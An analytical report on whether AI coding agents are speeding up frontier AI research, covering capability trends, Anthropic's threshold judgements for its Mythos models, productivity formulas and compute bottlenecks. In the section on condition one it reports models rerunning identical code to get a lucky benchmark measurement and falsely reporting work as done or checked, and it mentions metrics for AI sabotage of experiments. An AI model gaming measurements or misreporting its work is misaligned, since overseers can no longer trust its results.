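Even without a trial inside a lab, outsiders can look at the models that labs release. If AI has sped up research, models should be improving faster than before labs had coding agents. This test doesn't depend on lines of code or how productive staff feel. But models also improve for other reasons, and the result depends on how one measures improvement.

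### Measures of the pace

METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. This length is the model's time horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model takes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. The newer rate is 1.75 times as fast, which means the horizon grows about 8x a year instead of 3.3x.

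The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to place models and tests on a single scale. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability)).

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and 73% on a test one unit easier. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so the index can compare models that have few tests in common.

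Compute efficiency is a more direct measure of an R&D speedup. It improves when a lab needs less compute to train a model of a given ability, so it excludes gains from larger training runs. Suppose the compute needed normally falls to a third each year. If AI doubled the pace of research, it would fall to a ninth, because two years of gains would fit into one. Outsiders can't calculate compute efficiency without knowing how much compute each model took, which the leading labs no longer disclose. Most public arguments therefore rely on the time horizon and the index, which also rise when a lab trains a bigger model.

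### Fast growth before the agents

Anthropic's examples suggest that the time horizon was already growing fast before labs adopted coding agents. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and 8-fold in the second, doubling every four months.

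Claude Code didn't launch until February 2025, near the end of the faster year, and Anthropic's code output per engineer had been flat until then. If the horizon was already doubling every four months or faster in 2024, something other than coding agents started the faster growth. However, three models from one company are too few to date the change precisely, and a different starting model would give a different rate for the first year.

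METR's time horizon measure is also becoming less useful just when it might detect an effect. Code output per engineer at Anthropic rose most steeply in 2026, but by then METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

A shorter doubling time might not require faster research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers the possibility that models are learning general skills for working as agents. A model that can keep a project on track for a week may need few new skills to do so for two weeks. Each doubling would then be easier than the last, so the doubling time would shorten even if researchers worked at the same pace.

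### Other causes of a faster pace

Growth in compute is the most obvious alternative explanation. Spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But if compute grows at a steady rate, it should contribute about as much to improvement each year, which wouldn't explain a change of pace. Epoch AI expects the two labs' computing capacity to grow about fourfold again in 2026, close to OpenAI's recent rate.

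A lab can still produce a jump by putting an unusual amount of compute into one model. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If its training compute also rose fivefold, Anthropic brought forward about 14 months of compute growth at 4x a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same jump, also attributes much of it to larger or better pre-training. Its guess for the model's training compute is about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly on the industry's long-term trend, though perhaps above Anthropic's own. On either account, the faster pace may be temporary.

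New training methods can also raise scores, especially if a lab trains models on tasks that resemble the tests. METR ran Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and it did markedly better than Anthropic's public models. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for this kind of task.

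Finally, benchmarks saturate as models approach the maximum score. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years. In the formula above, a model four units above a test's difficulty scores 98.2%, and a model five units above scores 99.3%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference, so saturation can conceal a real acceleration as well as make a false one look plausible. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure the automation of AI research.

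The possible causes should leave different patterns.

| Cause | When the pace changes | What later models show | Compute needed for a given ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Some months after labs adopt agents | A pace that stays higher and rises as agents improve | Falls faster than before |
| One unusually large training run | With that model | The old pace, from a higher level | Falls at the usual rate |
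| A new method that people found | When labs adopt the method, with or without agents | A burst of progress that fades as the method matures | Drops quickly, then falls at the usual rate |
| Training aimed at the tests | When that training starts | Gains mostly on similar tests | Appears to fall, but only on those tests |

The best evidence that AI assistance is speeding up model improvement would be a lasting rise in compute efficiency that began after labs adopted agents and was largest at the labs that used them most. Even this would leave some doubt, because the labs with the most agents also have the most chips for experiments, which could explain the rise.

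### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research that requires the company to judge the cause of any acceleration. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company now defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research. Anthropic explained that faster progress from extra staff or chips doesn't count, because the company wants to detect AI speeding up AI development.

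Under this wording, research could accelerate a great deal without crossing the threshold. Kwa considers a case in which research compute grows eightfold in two years while AI's contribution rises to just under a doubling of the pace of research. In the formula he uses, the extra compute multiplies the pace by about 2.55, so the two together would make research about five times as fast.

For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier record-setting models and another to the scores of its later ones. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the later period, depending on which of the three previous models Anthropic chose as the dividing point.

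A range this wide is unsurprising with so few models. If the bend is at the model just before Mythos Preview, only two scores determine the later slope. Suppose scores normally rise by one point a month, and a new model scores six points above one from two months earlier. The later slope is then three times the earlier one, but an error of three points in either direction would change that ratio to 1.5 or 4.5. Anthropic also acknowledged that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

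Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled its pace. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to particular research advances. In interviews, the people who made those advances said they had done so without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish but gave outside reviewers more information. The researchers would know whether a model had suggested the key idea, but they might not know whether agents elsewhere in the company had saved them time by fixing a failed run or preparing an experiment.

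Anthropic also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed unreported contributions. It also estimated that the productivity gains its staff reported were far too small to double overall progress.

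Anthropic's remaining reason was that Mythos Preview couldn't have helped with the research that produced it, so any AI contribution to the bend came from earlier models. Anthropic wrote that even if AI had caused the bend, the model responsible "is not the one we are assessing".

In a footnote to his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt replied that this "seems backward", because if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. Anthropic was right about which models the bend reflects, but the threshold concerns what the new model can do, and if its predecessors caused a large acceleration, it probably can too. Greenblatt called the problem minor to moderate. It matters only if the interviews were wrong and AI did cause the bend. But Anthropic presented its four reasons as independent, and this one doesn't hold up on its own.

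According to Kwa, Anthropic concluded in April that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. The first conclusion depends on Anthropic's explanation of the bend in the trend line. The trend line alone can't support it, since most of the range of slope ratios is above 2.

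### Later determinations

Models released since then have made the bend easier to interpret. Suppose the old trend was one point a month and Mythos Preview scored six points above it. If the pace then returned to normal, a model released six months later would still be about six points above the old trend line. If the pace had permanently doubled, that model would be about 12 points above the line.

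In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. Mythos 5.1 later landed a similar distance above the line, and Anthropic described the April jump as a one-time event that had shifted the trend upwards. A one-time shift fits the explanations based on a larger model or a particular human discovery better than it fits a growing contribution from AI.

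Anthropic found a constant rate of improvement in the same month that it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the rate was accelerating. The first claim compares a new Claude model with Mythos Preview from two months earlier, and the second compares METR's recent time-horizon trend with an older one. A reader could cite either as Anthropic's view of whether AI progress is speeding up.

Anthropic relies mostly on daily use to judge condition one, whether a model could replace its researchers. While trying to make some code faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. In a sample of 886 uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic counted 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as done or checked. These failures are good reasons not to leave a model in charge of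 a project, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a model that needs supervision can still save its supervisor a lot of time.

In August Anthropic became less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold.

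Anthropic gave the same answer for Mythos 5.1. Its unpublished measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI, and the model fell short on its internal CoBench test. In this test, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. After ten working days of access, METR judged that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers. METR was not checking whether the model crossed Anthropic's threshold.

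In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also called internal use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". This weakens its April argument that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. Suppose new ideas have become harder to find, and the pace would have fallen by 40% without AI but stayed constant with it. AI would then have made research 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, but the trend line would show no change. A threshold that compares progress with past progress can therefore give a different result from one that compares it with what a lab would achieve without AI.

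OpenAI's "High" threshold is met when AI gives every researcher as much help as a mid-career engineer would. That isn't a rate of progress, so a company could reach the threshold without its models improving any faster than before. Google DeepMind's phrase "significantly accelerate" leaves more room for judgement than Anthropic's example of a doubling.

### Why this evidence comes late

A new model reflects research from months before its release. If research takes six months to reach a finished model, any benefit from Anthropic's eightfold code output in the second quarter of 2026 would first appear in models released late that year.

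A doubling would then take several more months to stand out from the noise. Anthropic sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 on its index. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 two years later, so scores rose by about 1.2 points a month on average. Doubling that pace would add another 1.2 points a month. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and the extra progress would take about four months to equal half the width of that interval. Some errors affect all models alike and cancel out in comparisons, which would shorten the wait. Even so, with the six months before release, a doubling might not be clear in the trend until most of a year after it began.

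Outsiders may have to wait longer than the labs for evidence of acceleration. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release an internal system it calls "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its Mythos models. If a lab's best model stays internal, a trend line based on public releases won't include it, even though the lab's researchers may already be using it. Anthropic can see such models and its own unpublished measures, but it says these measures also lag and that very recent acceleration would be difficult to detect with them.

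## Calculating a lab's overall speedup from individual productivity

A doubling of the pace of progress may take most of a year to show up in trends in model capability. Calculating the speedup from productivity figures is quicker but requires more assumptions. The first step uses the change in the amount of code to estimate the change in a researcher's whole output, and the second uses that result to estimate the lab's overall speedup. Both steps use a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs.

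### From code to the researcher

Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers now merge eight times as much code as before, and asks how much more a researcher achieves as a result. The answer is a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute. The simplest formula for the purpose is called Cobb-Douglas:

*Y* = *N*^*β* × *O*^(1 − *β*)

*Y* is the value of a researcher's work, *N* the quantity of code, *O* the quantity of everything else (planning, reading, discussing results), and *β* the share of working time that went to code before AI. With *β* at one half, this is the square-root formula used earlier for the invented researcher. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, the value of the work rises by a factor of

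*U* = *M*^*β*.

*U* is the serial labour acceleration. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, it is 8^0.5 = 2.83.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this choice. If researchers used to spend a third of their time on code, *U* is 2, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets that relationship vary with *σ*, the elasticity introduced with the GitHub study. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1 the inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and above 1 they are substitutes, like trains and buses. If researchers divide their time to get the most value from it, then

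*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Outsiders don't know *g*, but they do know *M*, which depends on it:

*M* = *g* × (share of time on code now ÷ share before AI).

For each value of *σ*, only one value of *g* produces eight times the code. Kwa worked these out for *β* = 0.5.

| Elasticity *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding, *g* | Share of time on code now | Labour acceleration, *U* |
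|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

*U* barely changes whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects offset each other. If they are complements, extra code is worth little by itself. But researchers then have a reason to spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, and the hours they saved went into other work. If they are substitutes, extra code is worth more, but researchers will have moved most of their hours into coding, so a smaller speedup would explain the eightfold rise.

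The near-perfect balance is a coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, the effect of *σ* on *U* is proportional to −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4. Raising *σ* from 1 to 1.5 increases *U* by 1% at eight times the code, but would increase it by 17% at 20 times, so the method will become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

With perfect complements (*σ* = 0), a worker who spends half the job outside coding can't produce eight times the code, because even instant coding could at most double it. In general, the amount of code can grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *β*).

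Kwa also doubts any elasticity below 0.5, because coding would then have to be more than 23 times faster and take up less than 17% of people's time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's estimate for developers on GitHub was 0.25. At Anthropic, that elasticity would mean coding had become about 270 times faster and took up 1.5% of the working week. Either code and other work substitute for each other more easily at Anthropic than on GitHub, or much of Anthropic's extra code is worth less than the formula assumes.

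### Discounting the extra code

In the formula, each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Dividing by 1.83, Kwa's correction for AI code being wordier, reduces the increase from 8 times to 4.4 times, and *U* to about 2.1.

AI may also speed up writing throwaway scripts far more than writing the code that runs a large experiment. To allow for this, Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes work is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes work. If half of coding time used to go to low-stakes work, eight times the code implies a speedup of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and *U* is 2.49. *U* ranges from 2.33 to 2.66, depending on how much of the code was low-stakes. Also correcting for wordiness lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

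Some new code is barely useful, but Kwa argues that it can't be worthless. If an agent cuts 25 hours of hand coding to one, a sensible person will ask for the code only if it is worth at least an hour of ordinary coding. That code is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the code people used to write, measured per hour of hand coding.

Both that argument and the whole calculation fail if people use their time badly. Suppose agents make coding five times faster, and researchers enjoy it so much that they go from spending 50% of their week on it to 80%. They produce 5 × 80/50 = 8 times as much code, the same increase Anthropic reports, but only 40% as much of everything else. Under the square-root formula, the value of their work rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79, not 2.83. An outsider who sees only the amount of code can't tell which case is true.

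The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help at all with work other than code. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. After weighing all these considerations, Kwa settles on about 2.5x.

If useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold, as his colleague Nate Rush suggested, the same formula gives a labour acceleration of 1.6x, close to the 1.55x that Greenblatt guessed for Anthropic by other means. The gap between 1.6x and 2.5x may therefore come entirely from disagreement about how useful the extra code is. Anthropic's figure includes engineers who build products, and if the gains are concentrated among them, its researchers have gained less.

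### From the researcher to the lab

Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt combines the two inputs in another Cobb-Douglas formula:

*R* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is the serial labour acceleration from the first step, *C* is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown, and *R* is the resulting R&D speedup. The exponents add to 1, so if everyone worked three times as fast with three times the compute, research would go three times as fast. We keep compute fixed (*C* = 1) to isolate the effect of AI assistance.

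Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up in this model. Overall AI progress, *P*, is then

*P* = ⅔ × *R* + ⅓.

If researchers worked four times as fast, as Anthropic's survey might suggest, *R* would be 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and *P* would be about 1.75. To double overall progress, *R* must be 2.5, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. That requires a labour acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

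Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents but puts the requirement at about 3.5x because he doubles *R* alone (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5), which would make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, so 5.3x matches it better. With *β* at one half, 3.5x corresponds to about 12 times the old amount of code, and 5.3x to about 28 times.

Both exponents are judgements. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they lead to very different results.

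| Labour exponent | Overall progress at 1.55x labour | At 2.5x | At 4x | At 40x | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 2.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 5.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.2x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 9.2x | 3.7x |

If the true labour acceleration is between Greenblatt's 1.55x and Kwa's 2.5x, AI has not doubled overall progress under any of these exponents. If it is 4x, whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the exponent.

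Software's two-thirds share is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon. Using 46% instead, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, doubling the overall pace of progress would take about an 8.2x increase in individual productivity.

Holding compute fixed also ignores the chips that the agents use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If agents took 5% of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, the R&D speedup would be about 2% smaller than the formula gives. If they took 20%, it would be about 10% smaller.

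### Testing Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling needs

In April, Anthropic calculated for Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". That would be about 40x, ten times the survey's 4x. Greenblatt is very skeptical that 40x would be needed, since in his model it would make progress 5.4 times as fast. For 40x to produce only a doubling, the labour exponent would have to be ln 2.5 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.25, which is lower than either of his two alternatives.

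The statement makes more sense if "uplift" means something else. If Anthropic privately estimated the true labour acceleration at 1.55x, ten times that is 15.5x, which would double progress with an exponent of about one third. Anthropic may instead have meant the gain over working without AI. Ten times a 43% gain is 430%, or 5.3x, which matches Greenblatt's figure exactly. Greenblatt also says Anthropic may expect its survey to show 40x by the time progress has doubled, because he thinks the answers mostly reflect general impressions.

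Anthropic hasn't published the model behind the statement, and its later disclosures make the reasoning harder to follow. In November it warned investors that it might "imminently" reach a doubling. Either uplift had grown enormously in seven months, Anthropic had changed how it converts uplift into progress, or the warning was mainly legal caution.

### Whether labour can make up for a shortage of compute

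Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30x. Beyond that, a shortage of compute might matter more than the formula allows. Under Cobb-Douglas, extra labour always helps, even if the number of chips stays the same. But if labour and compute are complements, fixed compute sets a maximum on output, however much labour is added.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling from a CES formula that gives labour and compute equal weight. The ceiling is 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), where *σ* is now the elasticity between these two inputs.

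| Elasticity between labour and compute | Fastest possible R&D speedup with today's compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | about 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | no ceiling |

Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of about 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, as an example of how strongly such inputs can depend on each other. With an elasticity of 0.6, Anthropic's statement could be literally true, because 40 times the labour would speed up R&D by 2.5x and overall progress by 2x. But even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could then never triple the speed of Anthropic's R&D on its present chips.

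Forethought finds any ceiling below 10x implausible, because abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software, while a washing machine factory has fewer such options. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones, and come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. Automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Forethought's own range for the elasticity is about 0.83 to 1. In that range, compute hardly limits an acceleration early on but could stop it later.

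Forethought also argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on compute itself, and that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the lab can afford. Some evidence supports this objection. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, describes research suggesting that the improvements worth most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, gives large gains in big models but fairly small gains in small ones, so a lab that ran only tiny experiments might have underrated it. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips,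 which meant researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier.

### Estimates from the labs' own spending

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, during which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs raise compute per employee by more than 1% when its relative price falls by 1%, compute and researchers are substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute isn't a hard bottleneck.

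Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run (its research compute divided by its training compute). The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The two results differ so much because chips became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive.

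The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just across the line from substitutes to complements.

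We can also estimate the labour exponent from spending. A lab that spends well moves money between staff and compute until the last dollar on each buys the same amount of progress. Under Cobb-Douglas, each input's exponent then equals its share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of the research budget at leading labs. Their central figure is two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. With that exponent, 4x labour would speed up overall progress by about 1.6x, and doubling the speed would take 8x labour.

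The company accounts examined earlier suggest a similar or lower share for staff. Staff made up 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. At Anthropic in 2025 the share was at most 41%, and probably much less, because that figure treats all spending other than compute as staff spending.

These shares may understate the exponent in Greenblatt's formula, because they reflect the value of hiring more people, while he is asking about making people faster. Suppose a workforce's useful output grows with its size to the power 0.7, as in the rule used earlier for parallel labour. A spending share of one third then corresponds to a serial exponent of about 0.42, and doubling overall progress would take a speedup of about 9x. This is close to the 8x that, on Greenblatt's understanding, is required in the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI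 2027 scenario. His own 5.3x therefore looks somewhat low, but 40x still looks too high.

### Work from 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". They think the outcome depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, which nobody has established. The paper has more than twenty authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

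Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for how well research tasks substitute for one another. The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so this figure doesn't support a low ceiling. Tadepalli mainly uses the model to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. It did in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, compared with only 2% for learning the exact elasticity.

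Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question with a simpler calculation. They estimate that algorithms must improve by about 15% to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index through software alone. Because ideas get harder to find, a lab then needs about 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same pace. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

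To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if AI had made employees four times as productive over that span, which they consider very likely an overestimate, each point would have multiplied staff productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Greenblatt's formula converts the 4x staff gain into a 2.15x speedup of R&D as a whole, or about 5% per point. But both per-point figures are averages, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

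### The data that would fix each number

Most of these disagreements concern quantities that labs could measure but haven't published.

| Quantity | Values in use | Lab data that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers' time on code before AI | 0.5 | Time records or calendars from 2024 |
| Increase in useful code | 2.5x to 8x | Researchers' code counted separately, with a sample checked for padding and value |
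| Elasticity between code and other work | Mostly 0.5 to 3 | The share of researchers' time that goes to code now |
| Labour exponent | 0.25 to 0.7 | R&D spending on staff, experiments and agents |
| Elasticity between labour and compute | About 0 to 2.6 | Results from teams with randomly assigned compute budgets |
| Share of progress from algorithms | 46% to two thirds | Training compute of models released since 2024 |

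The share of time researchers spend on code should be among the easiest figures to obtain. According to Kwa, the elasticity between code and other work is close to 1 if researchers still spend about half their time on code, and lower if they now spend much less. A large shift towards coding could also be a sign of poor use of time, since researchers may be coding more because they enjoy working with agents, not because code has become more valuable.

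The largest gap in estimating the labour exponent is the lack of data on how much labs spend on agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of R&D budgets that goes to inference. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a lab now treats agents as a minor tool or as a substitute for hiring.

Randomly assigning compute budgets would test the bottleneck directly, but it would leave some promising teams short of compute. As a less disruptive alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The labour exponent is 0.55 if doubling labour makes research 1.46 times as fast, and one third if it makes research 1.26 times as fast. Few managers could reliably distinguish these two speedups, but in Greenblatt's model, doubling the pace of progress requires a labour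 acceleration of about 5x with the first exponent and about 16x with the second.

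## Proposed metrics, reporting duties and outside checks

Labs could collect much of the missing data as part of their normal work. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work, and four from company records and policies. They cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the process. Some measure only oversight, such as the number of incidents in which AI systems tried to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour.

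### Measuring staff and compute

Four of the metrics bear directly on how labs use their researchers and chips. The last two columns give Chan and colleagues' own ratings.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | More time spent directing and checking AI | A change in company priorities | Moderate | Low to moderate |
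| Researcher headcount | Fewer researchers, or wider gaps in their performance | Funding cycles, the job market, a new strategy | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute usage | More internal inference, especially relative to external | More efficient methods, customer demand, pressure from investors | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Compute takes a larger share | Bigger training runs, chip prices, waste | High | Moderate |

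To measure time allocation, a lab would use software to separate research tasks, such as designing experiments and reading papers, from work with AI, such as prompting agents and reviewing their output. It would report the mean and median share of time in each category. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift towards work with AI as strong evidence of automation, but the shift wouldn't show how much faster the research goes. A researcher who spends 20 hours a week reviewing agents' code might be directing five times as much work as before, or fixing code she could have written herself in the same time. The data would still show what share of time now goes to code, which outsiders need to calculate a researcher's overall speedup.

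Headcount may keep growing until a lab can automate nearly all of its research, because AI can make each researcher more valuable while some tasks still need people. Chan and colleagues also want to know how much researchers' performance varies, because a widening gap could mean that some get far more out of AI than others. Labs could estimate performance from salaries, compute budgets, code commits or completed goals, but these are all poor measures of research, where a long unproductive period may precede a breakthrough. Headcount is easier to measure, since labs have staff records and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues would exclude people who build products on existing models and count each team separately, which could reveal, for example, that a lab was cutting its safety staff while its pre-training team grew.

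For compute, a lab would report how many operations it used for pre-training, mid-training (an intermediate stage, often on more specialised data), post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Comparing internal with external inference helps to distinguish automation from company growth. If both triple, the company may just be bigger, but if internal inference grows tenfold while external inference triples, staff are probably giving agents much more work. Software could sort most of the compute into these categories, with one classifier labelling the jobs staff submit to a cluster and another labelling agent and chat logs.

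The capital share needs only accounting data:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100,

where the total includes staff, compute and other costs. Suppose an invented lab spends $300 million a year on R&D compute, $90 million on research staff and $10 million on everything else. Its capital share is 75%. The next year it spends another $100 million on coding agents for its researchers and changes nothing else, so the share rises to 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. But the share would also reach 80% if the lab used no agents and the price of its chips rose by a third. That isn't far-fetched, since the market price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% during 2026.

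The distribution of compute would distinguish the two cases, because internal inference would be about a quarter of R&D compute in the first and none in the second. A high capital share also means little by itself, since Z.ai's prospectus implies a share of roughly 72% in the first half of 2025, when coding agents were still new.

### The last bottleneck

Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do most research tasks while one task left to humans, such as setting research direction, still limited the overall pace. The metrics would then show a lot of automation but little acceleration. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but change the metrics only slightly.

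A hypothetical research cycle takes people 100 days. If agents do 90 days of that work in one day and people still spend 10 days on decisions, the cycle takes 11 days. If agents later make those decisions too, in a tenth of a day, the cycle takes 1.1 days. Automating the first 90% of the work makes the cycle about nine times faster, and automating the remaining 10% makes it ten times faster again. In practice, experiments that need days of chip time would limit both gains.

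Token counts might barely show the second change, because high-level planning accounts for so few of the tokens that OpenAI's research agents produce. A survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions, another of the 14 metrics, would be more likely to detect it. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as only low to moderate, partly because a company must first define which decisions are high-stakes.

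Many of the metrics also record automation that has already happened. By the time they show a worrying trend, governments and labs may have much less time to respond.

### Who would see the figures

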